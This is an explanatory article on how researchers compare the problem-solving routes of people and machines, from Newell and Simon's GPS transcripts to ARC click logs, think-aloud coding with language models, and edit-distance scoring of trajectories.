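# Measuring process similarity between machine and human problem-solving

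## What it means for two solvers to reach an answer in the same way

Process similarity is how closely two problem-solvers' routes to an answer agree. A child and a pocket calculator both give 102 for 17 × 6, but this doesn't show that they worked it out in the same way. Measuring process similarity became a practical matter in the late 1950s, when a few researchers started to write computer programs as theories of human thinking. For a program to count as a theory of how people solve a problem, somebody had to show that it reached the answer in a similar way to a person. Researchers who study present-day AI systems, many of which write out long working before they answer, face the same question and use much of the same vocabulary.

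### Describing a route

That vocabulary comes mostly from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem-solving together from the 1950s to the 1970s. A small arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24, is enough to introduce it. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, with each number used exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 6.

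A *state* is the condition of the problem at one moment, which in this puzzle means the numbers still available. An *action* turns one state into another. For example, multiplying 4 by 6 uses up those two numbers and leaves 1, 2 and 24. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the states and actions a solver passes through on one problem, including false starts. The *problem space* is the set of all states the solver can represent, together with the actions that lead between them, so a trajectory is one path through the space.

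Newell and Simon's problem space is the solver's own representation of the puzzle, not its mathematical definition. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, describes it as containing the person's encoding of the starting position and the goal, the positions in between (whether reached or only imagined), and the concepts the person uses to describe all of these. Two players trying to make 24 from the same four numbers can therefore work in different problem spaces. One combines numbers and looks at what is left. The other works backwards from 24, looking for a pair of factors, so her states include a target still to be made. To compare the two trajectories, an investigator first has to choose one set of states in which to describe both.

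### Weak and strong equivalence

The standard version of the distinction between reaching the same answer and reaching it in the same way comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they do so by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations.

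Dawson illustrates the gap with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA imitated the conversational manner of a humanistic psychotherapist by fitting each incoming sentence to a template and assembling a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum did not intend it to model how people understand language, but some of the people who typed to it were still "very hard to convince" that they were not talking to a human being. ELIZA matched a person's output only while the conversation stayed within its templates. Within that range, a judge who saw only the replies could not tell a trick from understanding, and adding templates would have widened the range without changing the procedure.

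A numerical case makes the definition sharper. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes it from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that for any input *n* it computes

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

The hypothesis predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2528 for 8, and the machine returns both. Then the programmer explains that the machine computes the last term as (2*n* − *n*), doubling the number and then subtracting the original number. Both formulas give the same output for every input. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about the states the machine goes through to reach its answer, since only a machine running the second formula holds the value 2*n* at some point.

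He defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and if, in any system able to run both, every intermediate state of the first pairs off with exactly one intermediate state of the second. The pairing must also preserve the order of states. If the first procedure leads from state A to state B, the second must lead from A's partner to B's partner.

This leaves open what counts as a single step, and Pylyshyn thought that the whole notion depended on the answer. His example in *What is Cognitive Science?* is computer arithmetic. Computers do sums in binary, with special-purpose operations such as shifting digits along a register, while people use the methods they learned at school. A program that models a schoolchild's long division may go through all the right lines of working but use operations that no child has. Pylyshyn calls a system's built-in operations, together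 with its way of storing and retrieving information, its *functional architecture*. He argues that a theorist cannot call the model strongly equivalent to the person without independent grounds for choosing one architecture over another.

*Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book, repeats Newell and Simon's warning that the steps in a description of problem-solving can be too large or too small. If the steps are too large, the real problem-solving happens inside one of them and the description is superficial. An analyst of the Game of 24 who recorded "finds a pair that makes 24" as one action would leave out most of what needs explaining. If the steps are too small, the solver's choices start to look arbitrary, because the record does not show the higher-level plan that determined them. Pylyshyn's own criterion is that a basic operation must carry the solver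 from one meaningful state to another with none in between. Evidence of an intermediate state disqualifies an operation, but the theorist has no corresponding test for when to stop looking for one.

A claim that two solvers took the same steps is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the steps. An adult remembers that 4 × 6 is 24, a child may add six four times, and a computer manipulates binary digits. All three take the same step from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 6 to the numbers 1, 2 and 24, but they carry out the multiplication differently. Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's full sense requires solvers to match all the way down to their basic operations, and it either holds or fails. Process similarity is weaker and more practical, because it comes in degrees and an investigator can assess it at a chosen level.

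### Three kinds of evidence

Two weakly equivalent procedures produce the same outputs, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart. Newell and Simon called this evidence second-order effects, meaning behaviour that a solver produces as an unintended by-product of solving the problem. Pylyshyn distinguished three kinds of such evidence.

Relative complexity evidence concerns which problems are hard for a solver. The investigator ranks a set of problems by how long people take and again by how many steps the model needs, then compares the two rankings. Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s show how such a comparison can distinguish between procedures that always give the same answers. Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. A person might search the remembered list and stop on finding the digit, or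 might always search to the end. Someone who stops early searches, on average, half the list before saying "yes" and all of it before saying "no", so each extra digit should slow the "yes" answers half as much as the "no" answers. Sternberg found that it slowed both equally. People apparently scan the entire list, even though stopping early would be more efficient.

Errors are the second kind of evidence. Children's subtraction mistakes often follow a pattern, even when they look careless. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will get 45 for 52 − 17 and will make the same sort of mistake whenever the lower digit is larger. Pylyshyn cites the BUGGY model, which John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978 and others extended. Its designers worked from children's errors alone, without timings or spoken reports, and had to assume many very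 detailed sub-procedures to account for them. Dawson gives the example that people who glimpse a letter mistake E for F more often than F for E. This is expected if people detect strokes one by one and sometimes miss one, since an E without its bottom stroke is an F.

The third kind, intermediate state evidence, is the most direct evidence of the route. Two strongly equivalent systems pass through the same states between the question and the answer, so the investigator tries to find out what those states were. The main source is a record of what people say when they think aloud. This method has well-known weaknesses, and researchers have supplemented it with video of hand movements and records of where the eyes rest. Pylyshyn points out that a state a person did pass through shows that the process had a step there, but a gap in the record shows very little, because people leave things out.

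Buller objects to all three. He argues that error rates cannot favour one rival theory over another, because the rivals are by definition weakly equivalent to the person and so already reproduce the person's mistakes. This is logically correct, but researchers seldom have two theories that both reproduce every mistake, and errors are mostly useful earlier, for eliminating theories that produce the wrong ones. On spoken reports, he observes that someone who says he noticed that a rule of logic applied has reported a result, which many different sequences of finer steps could have produced. This objection is serious for anyone who wants strong equivalence down to the basic operations, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to compare states at the level at which people can report them.

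Buller's most elaborate argument concerns timing. How long a procedure takes depends on the machine that runs it, so the only workable comparison is between the number of steps in the theory and the number of seconds the person took. Buller argues that this comparison is sound only if a given type of computational state always corresponds to the same type of brain state. If the brain could carry out the same step in physically different ways on different occasions, more steps need not mean more time. He concludes that research on mental procedures has to proceed together with research on the brain.

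### The first detailed comparisons

Newell and Simon came to focus on intermediate states through a program they had not designed as a psychological model. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. They knew the standard argument that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", and replied that nobody had specified another mechanism that could find the proofs in reasonable time. The only alternative was exhaustive search, which they estimated would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years for some proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. That was a fair reply in 1958, but it works only while there is a single candidate mechanism.

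Newell and his colleagues also had some evidence about what makes a problem difficult. Their program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, failed without them, and succeeded after fifteen minutes when given one of them as a hint. They wrote that people show the same dependence on order and hints. For a closer comparison, they proposed having the computer print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, so that an investigator could compare the printout with a person's scratch paper or spoken thoughts on the same problem. They could not do this yet because the existing experiments on people, by O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson, used somewhat different logic problems. They were repeating those experiments and adapting their program to match.

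The comparison appeared in 1961, in Newell and Simon's *GPS, A Program that Simulates Human Thought*. An engineering student stood before a blackboard with two expressions on it and a list of twelve rules for rewriting such expressions. He had to turn

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

into

~(~Q · P).

To a logician, the dot means "and", the horseshoe (⊃) means "implies" and the tilde means "not", but the student could treat the task as a game with marks. He talked throughout as he named rules and the experimenter wrote up the results. The transcript is a *reasoning trace*, a spoken or written record of a solver's reasoning, which may or may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

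GPS, the General Problem Solver, worked on the same problem by comparing the current expression with the target, picking a difference, and choosing a rule that reduces differences of that type. When the rule did not fit the expression, the program set a subgoal of changing the expression so that the rule would fit. It printed every goal as it went, and Newell and Simon put this printout next to the transcript.

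The student and GPS began in similar ways. Both first chose a rule that keeps one side of an "and" expression and discards the other. The student proposed it at once, then withdrew it because he would lose either the Q or the P. GPS chose it to get rid of R, which the target does not contain, then produced each half of the expression in turn and rejected both because each lacked a letter. The student next wanted to remove the horseshoes (the "implies" signs) so that he could use a rule that pulls out a common term from two brackets. He picked a rule that replaces "implies" with "or". GPS set the same goal and picked the same rule. They differed slightly in how they used it, because the student asked for the change on both sides at once, while GPS made it on the left and then on the right.

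GPS and the student both now had (~R v ~P) · (R v Q), where v means "or". Both were blocked, because one R had a tilde and the other did not. Both returned to the rule they had just used, since it also changes signs. GPS applied it to the right-hand side of the current expression, which turned the "or" there back into a horseshoe (⊃). The student instead said that he should have used the rule only on the left, and he had the experimenter apply it that way to the original line. Both ended up with the same expression, (~R v ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q), so a comparison of states alone would have counted this step as a match. But Newell and Simon conceded that their program had nothing that corresponded to going back and correcting an earlier move. They suggested that the student saw applying the rule in reverse as undoing what he had done.

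Newell and Simon claimed that if a program's behaviour fits a person's transcript closely enough, the program is a good theory of that person's problem-solving. The claim is modest because it concerns one person on one kind of task. But they judged the fit by reading the program's record and the transcript side by side, over the opening stretch of a single session, and gave no measure of fit or threshold for "closely enough".

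*Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon's 1972 book, gave a figure for how closely a program matched a person's problem-solving. Dawson recounts the best-known case, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5 given. From one person's transcript, Newell and Simon drew a *problem behaviour graph*, in which each node is a state of the person's knowledge and each link is a step to the next. When the person abandoned a line of thought and returned to an earlier state, Newell and Simon drew that state again lower down and continued from there, so the graph preserved the dead ends. They derived 14 condition–action rules from the 238-node graph and built them into a program, which accounted for about 80% of the graph. The match is impressive for so long a record, but some of it must be due to deriving the rules from the same graph.

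### One puzzle, three solvers

The Game of 24 with 1, 2, 4 and 6 is small enough to show why a figure of this kind needs a definition. In the following invented example, a person and two machines visit seven states between them.

| State | Numbers left | How a solver gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1, 2, 4, 6 | the start |
| D | 1, 2, 10 | from S, by 4 + 6 |
| E | 1, 20 | from D, by 2 × 10 |
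| A | 1, 2, 24 | from S, by 4 × 6 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | from S, by 2 − 1 |
| B | 1, 24 | from A, by 2 − 1, or from C, by 4 × 6 |
| G | 24 | from B, by 1 × 24 |

The person adds 4 and 6, doubles the result, sees that 1 and 20 will not make 24, goes back to the start and then succeeds. The trajectories, with a second S wherever a solver starts again, are these:

- Person: S D E S A B G
- Machine 1: S A B G
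- Machine 2: S D E S C B G

All three reach the same solution, 4 × 6 × (2 − 1), so their answers don't distinguish them. Machine 1 follows the person's successful route exactly but never makes the person's mistake. Machine 2 makes the same mistake and recovers from it at the same point. It also performs all the same arithmetic as the person, but it subtracts 1 from 2 before multiplying 4 by 6, so it passes through C, which the person never visited, instead of A. Which machine is more like the person?

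## Recording human and machine steps in a common form

To judge which machine is more like the person, an investigator needs all three routes in the same notation. The invented trajectories were written that way, but real records aren't. A person leaves a log of mouse clicks or a recording of speech, while a machine leaves a list of executed actions or pages of written reasoning. Someone has to collect each record, divide it into steps, label the steps using a vocabulary that fits both solvers, and check that a second coder would choose the same labels. A mistake at any of these stages can make two solvers look more alike or less alike than they are.

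### Logs of clicks

Clicks are the easiest human record to collect in bulk. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) logged the clicks of 1,729 people working on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 800 public puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

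Most participants got five puzzles, with three attempts at each. They could recolour one cell or several, fill a whole area, copy and paste, resize the grid, undo an action or start again. The software stored every action, about 586,000 over 15,744 attempts. Ten to twelve people worked on a typical puzzle, so an investigator can compare people with each other as well as with a machine. About a tenth of the expected data is missing because people left early. If they were the ones having the most trouble, the logs contain too few of their action sequences.

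The size of a step in a click log depends on the design of the interface, so the log is less objective than it looks. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people 75 of the same puzzles with a simpler editor, and defined a step as one position on the grid and the colour applied there. Turning a region of thirty cells blue is one step with H-ARC's fill tool and thirty in Ahn's editor, though the people doing it may have had exactly the same idea.

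A log also omits the thinking that comes before the clicks. If a person works out the entire rule before touching the grid, the log shows only how they carried it out. LeGris and colleagues partly addressed this in two ways. For people who went on to solve the puzzle, they added up the pauses of at least five seconds between actions. The total averaged 1 minute 6 seconds per attempt on the easier half of the puzzles and 1 minute 37 seconds on the harder half. Pauses are evidence of thinking, but they don't show what the person thought about. LeGris and colleagues also asked people to write down the rule after their first attempt, before telling them whether they were right. This records the hypothesis a person settled on, but not the ones they rejected. In their larger experiment, Ahn and colleagues put the examples and the editor on separate screens, so that each return to the examples was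 logged too.

A log of someone's clicks can be misleading. Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, studied ARCTraj, another collection of ARC logs, and described three ways a person's actions can fail to match a good plan for the puzzle. First, the editor may lack the right tool. A person who wants to crop a grid, for example, has to copy, paste and resize instead. Second, the tool may exist but the person doesn't know how to use it. In one illustration, somebody takes 16 actions to move an object square by square, when copying and pasting would have taken two. Third, the person may have misunderstood the puzzle and carried out the wrong plan.

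ARCTraj doesn't record what people intended, so Kim and colleagues inferred it. They identified grids that many people passed through on the same puzzle, which they called popular states, and treated everything a person did between two popular states as serving one intention. When a person took several steps to make a change, they attributed this to unfamiliarity with the tools if a single available command would have made the same change, and to the editor if no such command existed. If the final grid was wrong, they attributed the error to the person's plan.

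| Diagnosis | Share of intentions | Share of actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mismatch | 91.11% | 49.57% |
| Missing tool | 4.15% | 27.54% |
| Unfamiliar tool | 2.31% | 11.30% |
| Wrong plan | 2.43% | 11.59% |

About half of the logged actions came from fewer than a tenth of the intentions, and missing tools alone accounted for more than a quarter of the actions. A similarity score that counts every action equally would therefore depend heavily on how people coped with the editor. A machine that had a crop command and used it would score as unlike these people, even if it had the same plan.

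Slips are harder to deal with. A person may understand the rule, click the wrong cell and submit the grid without noticing. Kim and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish this person's log from that of someone who misunderstood the rule, so they count both as a wrong plan. Ahn and colleagues' measure of efficiency has a similar problem. It divides the number of edits a person made by the smallest number that would have produced the same grid, and they note that a high ratio can reflect redundant edits, slips or exploration. The difference matters when comparing processes, because exploration is part of the reasoning, unlike a slip of the mouse.

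The diagnosis also depends on how many states are popular. Kim and colleagues call a state popular if the number of people who visited it is at least the square root of the number who tried the puzzle. They tried two other thresholds, and the typical number of popular states ranged from 6.5 to 11.4. They regard these figures as similar, but the difference could matter in their own illustration. If only the starting grid and the correct answer are popular, the 16 small moves belong to one long workaround for the missing crop command. If some of the grids in between are also popular, the same moves become a separate intention, and the diagnosis changes to unfamiliarity with the tools.

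### Recordings of speech

In the think-aloud method, the experimenter asks people to say whatever comes to mind as they work, then treats the transcript as evidence of the process. The transcript can capture ideas that a person considers and drops without acting on them, which click logs don't record. The method's main drawback has been the labour of coding the transcripts. Partly for this reason, Newell and Simon's comparisons involved one person at a time. Kowalski and VanLehn, in *Cirrus*, called the analysis of such transcripts "notoriously difficult".

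In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate protocol analysis. Their program, PAS-I, analysed transcripts of people solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and produced the problem behaviour graph that Newell and Simon had been drawing by hand. They wanted to save time and hoped that fixed rules would be more objective than a human coder.

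A person first transcribed the tape and divided the transcript into segments, each about a single topic. PAS-I searched each segment for key words and turned it into statements in a fixed notation, for example that R equals 7 or that the person is working on the second column. It then grouped each operation with the facts it used and produced, and added the groups to the graph one by one. When a new fact contradicted an earlier one, PAS-I returned to a previous state and started a new branch.

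The hardest part was filling in what people had left unsaid. PAS-I was built on the assumption that everything a person knows about the puzzle came from some earlier operation, so when no recorded operation explained a fact, the program searched for one that could have produced it. In one worked example, the fact is that R equals 7. The leftmost column of the sum is D + G = R, and D is 5, so the person might have got 7 from a G of 2. The second column from the right is L + L = R, with 1 carried over from 5 + 5, so the person might instead have tried 3 for L. PAS-I chose the second explanation because it agreed better with what the person already seemed to know, and added the missing steps to the graph.

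This is a sensible inference, and a human coder would do much the same. But the finished graph contains steps that nobody spoke, and the theory behind the program determined them. If an investigator compared the graph with a machine built on the same theory, the inferred steps would raise the score without being evidence of similarity. Waterman and Newell also gave PAS-I the problem space in advance, and they had not yet checked whether a different graph might fit the same transcript equally well. *PAS-II* describes their next version as interactive and "task-free", meaning that it was not tied to one type of puzzle.

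### Thinking aloud at scale

Modern speech recognition and language models made it practical to code thousands of transcripts automatically. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used both to study the Game of 24. They recruited 700 people online, asked 640 of them to think aloud, and gave the other 60 the same task without asking them to speak. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Every twenty seconds the software checked for a voice and reminded quiet participants to talk.

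Of the 6,400 trials, the researchers discarded 1,240 because the transcript had no relevant content, and another 174 because they came from speakers who had already had at least half of their trials discarded. They also dropped 17 trials with damaged audio and 22 in which the problem repeated a practice problem. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people. The sample is very large for think-aloud research, but it includes only trials in which people talked about the task, and they may solve problems somewhat differently when they are silent.

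The researchers coded each transcript as a search graph. Its nodes are states, like S, A and B in the invented example, and its links are arithmetic operations. If a person sets a subgoal, such as looking for a pair of factors of 24, the graph has a link running backwards from 24. A language model read each transcript and wrote a short program that built the graph. Software then checked the graph for impossible arithmetic and sent it back for correction up to five times.

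To check the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They compared the graphs using graph edit distance, the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another, adjusted for size. The two researchers agreed with each other significantly more than any of the seven language models tested agreed with them. But for the best three models, the range of human-model scores overlapped substantially with the range of human-human scores, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe the reliability as moderate. They used the graphs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest detectable errors. The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 trials, so coding the full set by hand would have taken about 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

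The two human coders were both authors of the study, and they used the same instructions and error checker. Their agreement indicates that people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently, but it can't establish that a graph matches what the participant was thinking. The language model also saw the equation that the participant submitted, so it could often reconstruct the successful route from the answer. The equation didn't help it reconstruct false starts, which are what distinguishes the person from Machine 1.

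The choice of coder affected at least one finding. In Claude's graphs, people who set one subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for people who set none. When the researchers repeated the analysis with graphs from two other models, this pattern was weaker or not statistically significant. They note that those two models made many more errors, which is a good reason to prefer Claude's graphs, but a study that used only one of the other models would have reported a different result about human reasoning.

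Asking people to speak may also change what they do. On the problems that both groups attempted, people who thought aloud solved 49% and those who worked silently solved 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The speakers also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. But the same problems were hard for both groups. Accuracy across problems correlated at 0.79 between the speaking and silent groups and at 0.83 between random halves of the speaking group, and these correlations did not differ significantly. This fits an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Speaking therefore seems mainly to slow people down. The evidence on whether it changes how they solve problems is indirect, though, because there are no transcripts from the silent group to compare.

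The graphs show that people's routes have a good deal in common. Wurgaft and colleagues used a Gini index to measure how strongly people clustered around the same sequences of operations. The index would be 0 if every sequence were unique and 1 if all were identical. They compared people with a simulated agent that chose legal operations at random and tried as many of them as the people did. People clustered much more than the random agent, especially on sequences of two or three operations, so they share habits that a machine's steps can be compared with. But the random agent is a weak baseline, because any solver with a mild preference for addition over division would also cluster more than chance.

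A record of steps can suggest why people failed a problem, which a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show. For example, participants solved 20% of the trials on problems that require division, against 59% on the rest. Of the people who failed a division problem, 47% had no division in their graphs, so apparently it didn't occur to them. However, a person who silently considered division and rejected it would look the same in the graph as a person who never thought of it.

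### What machines leave behind

Machine records are easiest to compare with human ones when both solvers use the same controls. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles, consists of small interactive environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that people and AI systems received the same information and the same list of available actions. It has released 342 step-by-step human replays of its 25 public environments. An investigator comparing these with a machine's actions hardly needs to code the steps, because the actions have the same names in both records. The comparison still has the other weaknesses of logs, which record slips and miss silent planning.

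Often a machine takes no actions that can be compared with a person's. LeGris and colleagues compared their human data with two AI systems from 2024. One wrote out the finished grid in a single response, and the other generated roughly 8,000 computer programs and submitted their most common outputs. Neither system had clicked on anything, so the researchers compared the wrong answers of people and machines rather than the steps that led to them.

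The usual substitute for a transcript of speech is the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, which researchers can divide into steps and code in much the same way. This reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, a 2026 study of such reasoning, treats each sentence as one step. This rule is easy to apply, but a sentence like "4 plus 6 is 10, times 2 is 20, and that's no good" contains two operations and a decision to give up, while "Let me think about this" contains no operation or decision.

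Other researchers label steps by the kind of thinking involved. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, an October 2026 study, sorts the contents of 3,376 reasoning traces from two models into categories such as meta-reasoning (reflection on the reasoning itself). Two people independently re-annotated a random sample as a check. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) applies a single vocabulary of 28 elements, including verification and backtracking, to about 192,000 traces from 18 models and to 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. These elements are general enough to describe almost any problem, but they leave out detail. For example, a solver who abandons 4 + 6 and a solver who abandons 6 − 4 have both backtracked, and the label doesn't preserve what either of them tried.

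Steps can also be compared without labels. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, a 2026 comparison of models with learners, uses another model to convert each remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This avoids arguments over categories, but what counts as similar then depends on the model that does the conversion. For example, "4 plus 6 is 10" and "4 times 6 is 24" are alike in wording and topic, yet they lead to different states of the puzzle. An investigator can't tell from the score alone how much each of these facts affected it.

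Human and machine traces also differ in how much they leave out. People stop talking when they are busy, while a language model may write down every attempt. A coder who treats both as complete records will conclude that the machine explored more than the person did.

### How the vocabulary affects the score

The invented Game of 24 example shows how much these choices can matter. Ahn and colleagues compare two people's edits by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct steps both people took divided by the number of distinct steps at least one of them took. This measure ignores order and repetition. The table applies it to the person and each machine under different codings.

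| What the coder records | Person and Machine 1 | Person and Machine 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculations performed | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Numbers left | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Attempts, marked as failed or successful | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Calculations, if the person keeps quiet about the failed attempt | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The solvers are the same in every row. If the coder records calculations, Machine 2 matches the person perfectly and Machine 1 scores much lower. If the coder records the numbers left, the machines score almost the same, because Machine 2 loses points for passing through C instead of A. If the coder records only failed and successful attempts, Machine 2 gets a perfect score, but so would a machine whose failed attempt was nothing like the person's. If the person doesn't mention the failed attempt, the first result is exactly reversed.

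The vocabulary also determines which differences a score can detect. One of Wurgaft's participants might say, "There has to be some multiplication here", but the researchers acknowledge that their graphs cannot represent such a remark. A person who reasons that way and a machine that happens to try multiplication next would get identical records.

Checking the coders does not solve this problem, because two people could agree on every label in the first row of the table and Machine 2 would still score 1.00. A better safeguard is to choose the vocabulary to suit the purpose of the comparison before looking at the scores, and then to check whether another reasonable vocabulary ranks the machines in the same order. For example, the coding needs to retain false starts if the purpose is to find out whether a machine makes human-like ones, but can omit them if the purpose is to study how a solver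 organises a successful solution. The latter purpose also requires keeping the order of the calculations, which the perfect score in the first row does not reflect.

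## Comparing the order of steps

Jaccard similarity gave Machine 2 a perfect score even though Machine 2 did two of the person's calculations in the opposite order. To take order into account, researchers usually write each trajectory as a string of symbols and measure how far apart the strings are. The two most common measures are edit distance and dynamic time warping. They can give conflicting results, and both are sensitive to things that have little to do with how a solver thinks, such as the length of the record.

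### Counting edits

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The usual version, in which every edit counts as 1, is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in the 1960s in work on error-correcting codes.

With short sequences it's easy to find the answer by eye. The person's trajectory in the Game of 24 was S D E S A B G and Machine 1's was S A B G, so three deletions turn the first into the second. For longer sequences, a computer builds up the answer from the beginnings of the two strings. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the edit distance between the first *i* states of one trajectory and the first *j* states of the other. Turning *i* states into nothing takes *i* deletions, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and in the same way *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

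*D*(*i*, *j*) = min [ *c* + *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), 1 + *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), 1 + *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) ]

Here *c* is 0 if the two latest states are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are pairing the two latest states, deleting the latest state of the first trajectory, and inserting the latest state of the second. The table shows the result for the person (down the side) and Machine 1 (along the top).

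| | start | S | A | B | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For the cell in row D and column A, moving from above or from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2. Moving diagonally gives 0 + 1 = 1, because D and A differ. The cell takes the smaller value, 1, since one substitution turns S D into S A. Lower down, where row A meets column A, the states match, so the diagonal step adds 0 and the 3 carries over. The bottom right-hand cell gives the distance between the complete trajectories, 3.

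The same calculation for Machine 2 (S D E S C B G) gives 1, since replacing A with C is enough. The distance cannot exceed the length of the longer sequence, so dividing by that length gives a score between 0 and 1. Machine 1 scores 3/7 (0.43) and Machine 2 scores 1/7 (0.14). By this measure, Machine 2 is much more like the person.

But if the coder drops abandoned attempts from all three records, the person's trajectory becomes S A B G, Machine 1's is still S A B G, and Machine 2's becomes S C B G. The machines' distances from the person are now 0 and 1, so the ranking has reversed. The result is worse if the false start is missing only from the person's record because he tried it silently. Machine 2 is then four edits from the person and scores badly for a mistake that the person also made.

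### Dividing by length

The number of edits between two trajectories is at least the difference in their lengths, because each extra state takes an edit to remove. Machine 1 has three fewer states than the person and is three edits away, so it has the best score any four-state trajectory could get. Dividing by 7 puts the score on the same scale as scores from other problems, but a solver that takes fewer steps than the person is still penalized.

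*ARCHER* (2026) follows the usual method, dividing the edit distance between a small language model's steps and a reference solution by the length of the longer of the two. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents operating a Windows computer with people doing the same 43 tasks. It instead cuts the longer record to the length of the shorter before comparing them, then divides the edit distance by that length.

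In the Game of 24, this means comparing Machine 1's S A B G with the person's first four states, S D E S. Only the opening S matches, so the score is 3/4, far worse than before. But a machine that tried S D E and then gave up would score a perfect 0. Chi and colleagues warn about this risk, which was present in their own data, where the three main agents averaged between 16 and 19 actions per task and people averaged 30.

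Chi and colleagues' own agent, which has separate modules for functions such as perception and memory, had an average distance of 0.511 from people. A standard agent scored 0.595, and one prompted to behave like a human user scored 0.612. People were 0.344 from each other. The new agent's advantage was no longer statistically significant after Chi and colleagues allowed for how much people varied on each task. They sorted actions into only eight types, such as click, scroll and text entry, without regard to the target, so clicking "Save" and clicking "Cancel" would count as the same step.

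### Seventy-four edits

A raw edit distance is hard to interpret when the records are long. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) reported one for people solving ARC puzzles in *Fast and flexible*, which they believed was the first behavioural study of human performance on ARC. They recruited 95 people online and randomly picked 40 puzzles from those with a single test grid and an answer no larger than 15 × 15. Each person got ten puzzles, so about 24 people tried each one. Participants built their answers from a blank 3 × 3 grid, using much the same tools as those in H-ARC, and had three attempts. On the average puzzle, 83.8% of people succeeded.

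To compare routes, Johnson and colleagues numbered every grid that anyone produced on a puzzle and wrote each person's route as a string of these numbers. They then averaged the edit distances between every pair of strings for the same puzzle. For correct attempts, the average across puzzles was 74 edits, with a standard deviation of 53.

The size of the answer accounts for some of this apparent disagreement among people who all finished with the same grid. A larger grid usually takes more actions to complete, which leaves more room for one person's record to be much longer than another's. Johnson and colleagues point this out, but they also found that puzzles with answers of the same size differed in how much people's routes varied, so size can't be the whole explanation. They didn't divide by the length of the strings, so we can't tell from the figure of 74 how much of the variation is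 left once length is taken into account.

Even a figure adjusted for length could be misleading. If the answer is a row of ten blue cells, one person might colour them from left to right and another from right to left. Their records share only the blank row and the finished row. The nine grids in between all differ, so the records are nine edits apart. Yet both people had the same idea about the puzzle, and neither hesitated or made a mistake.

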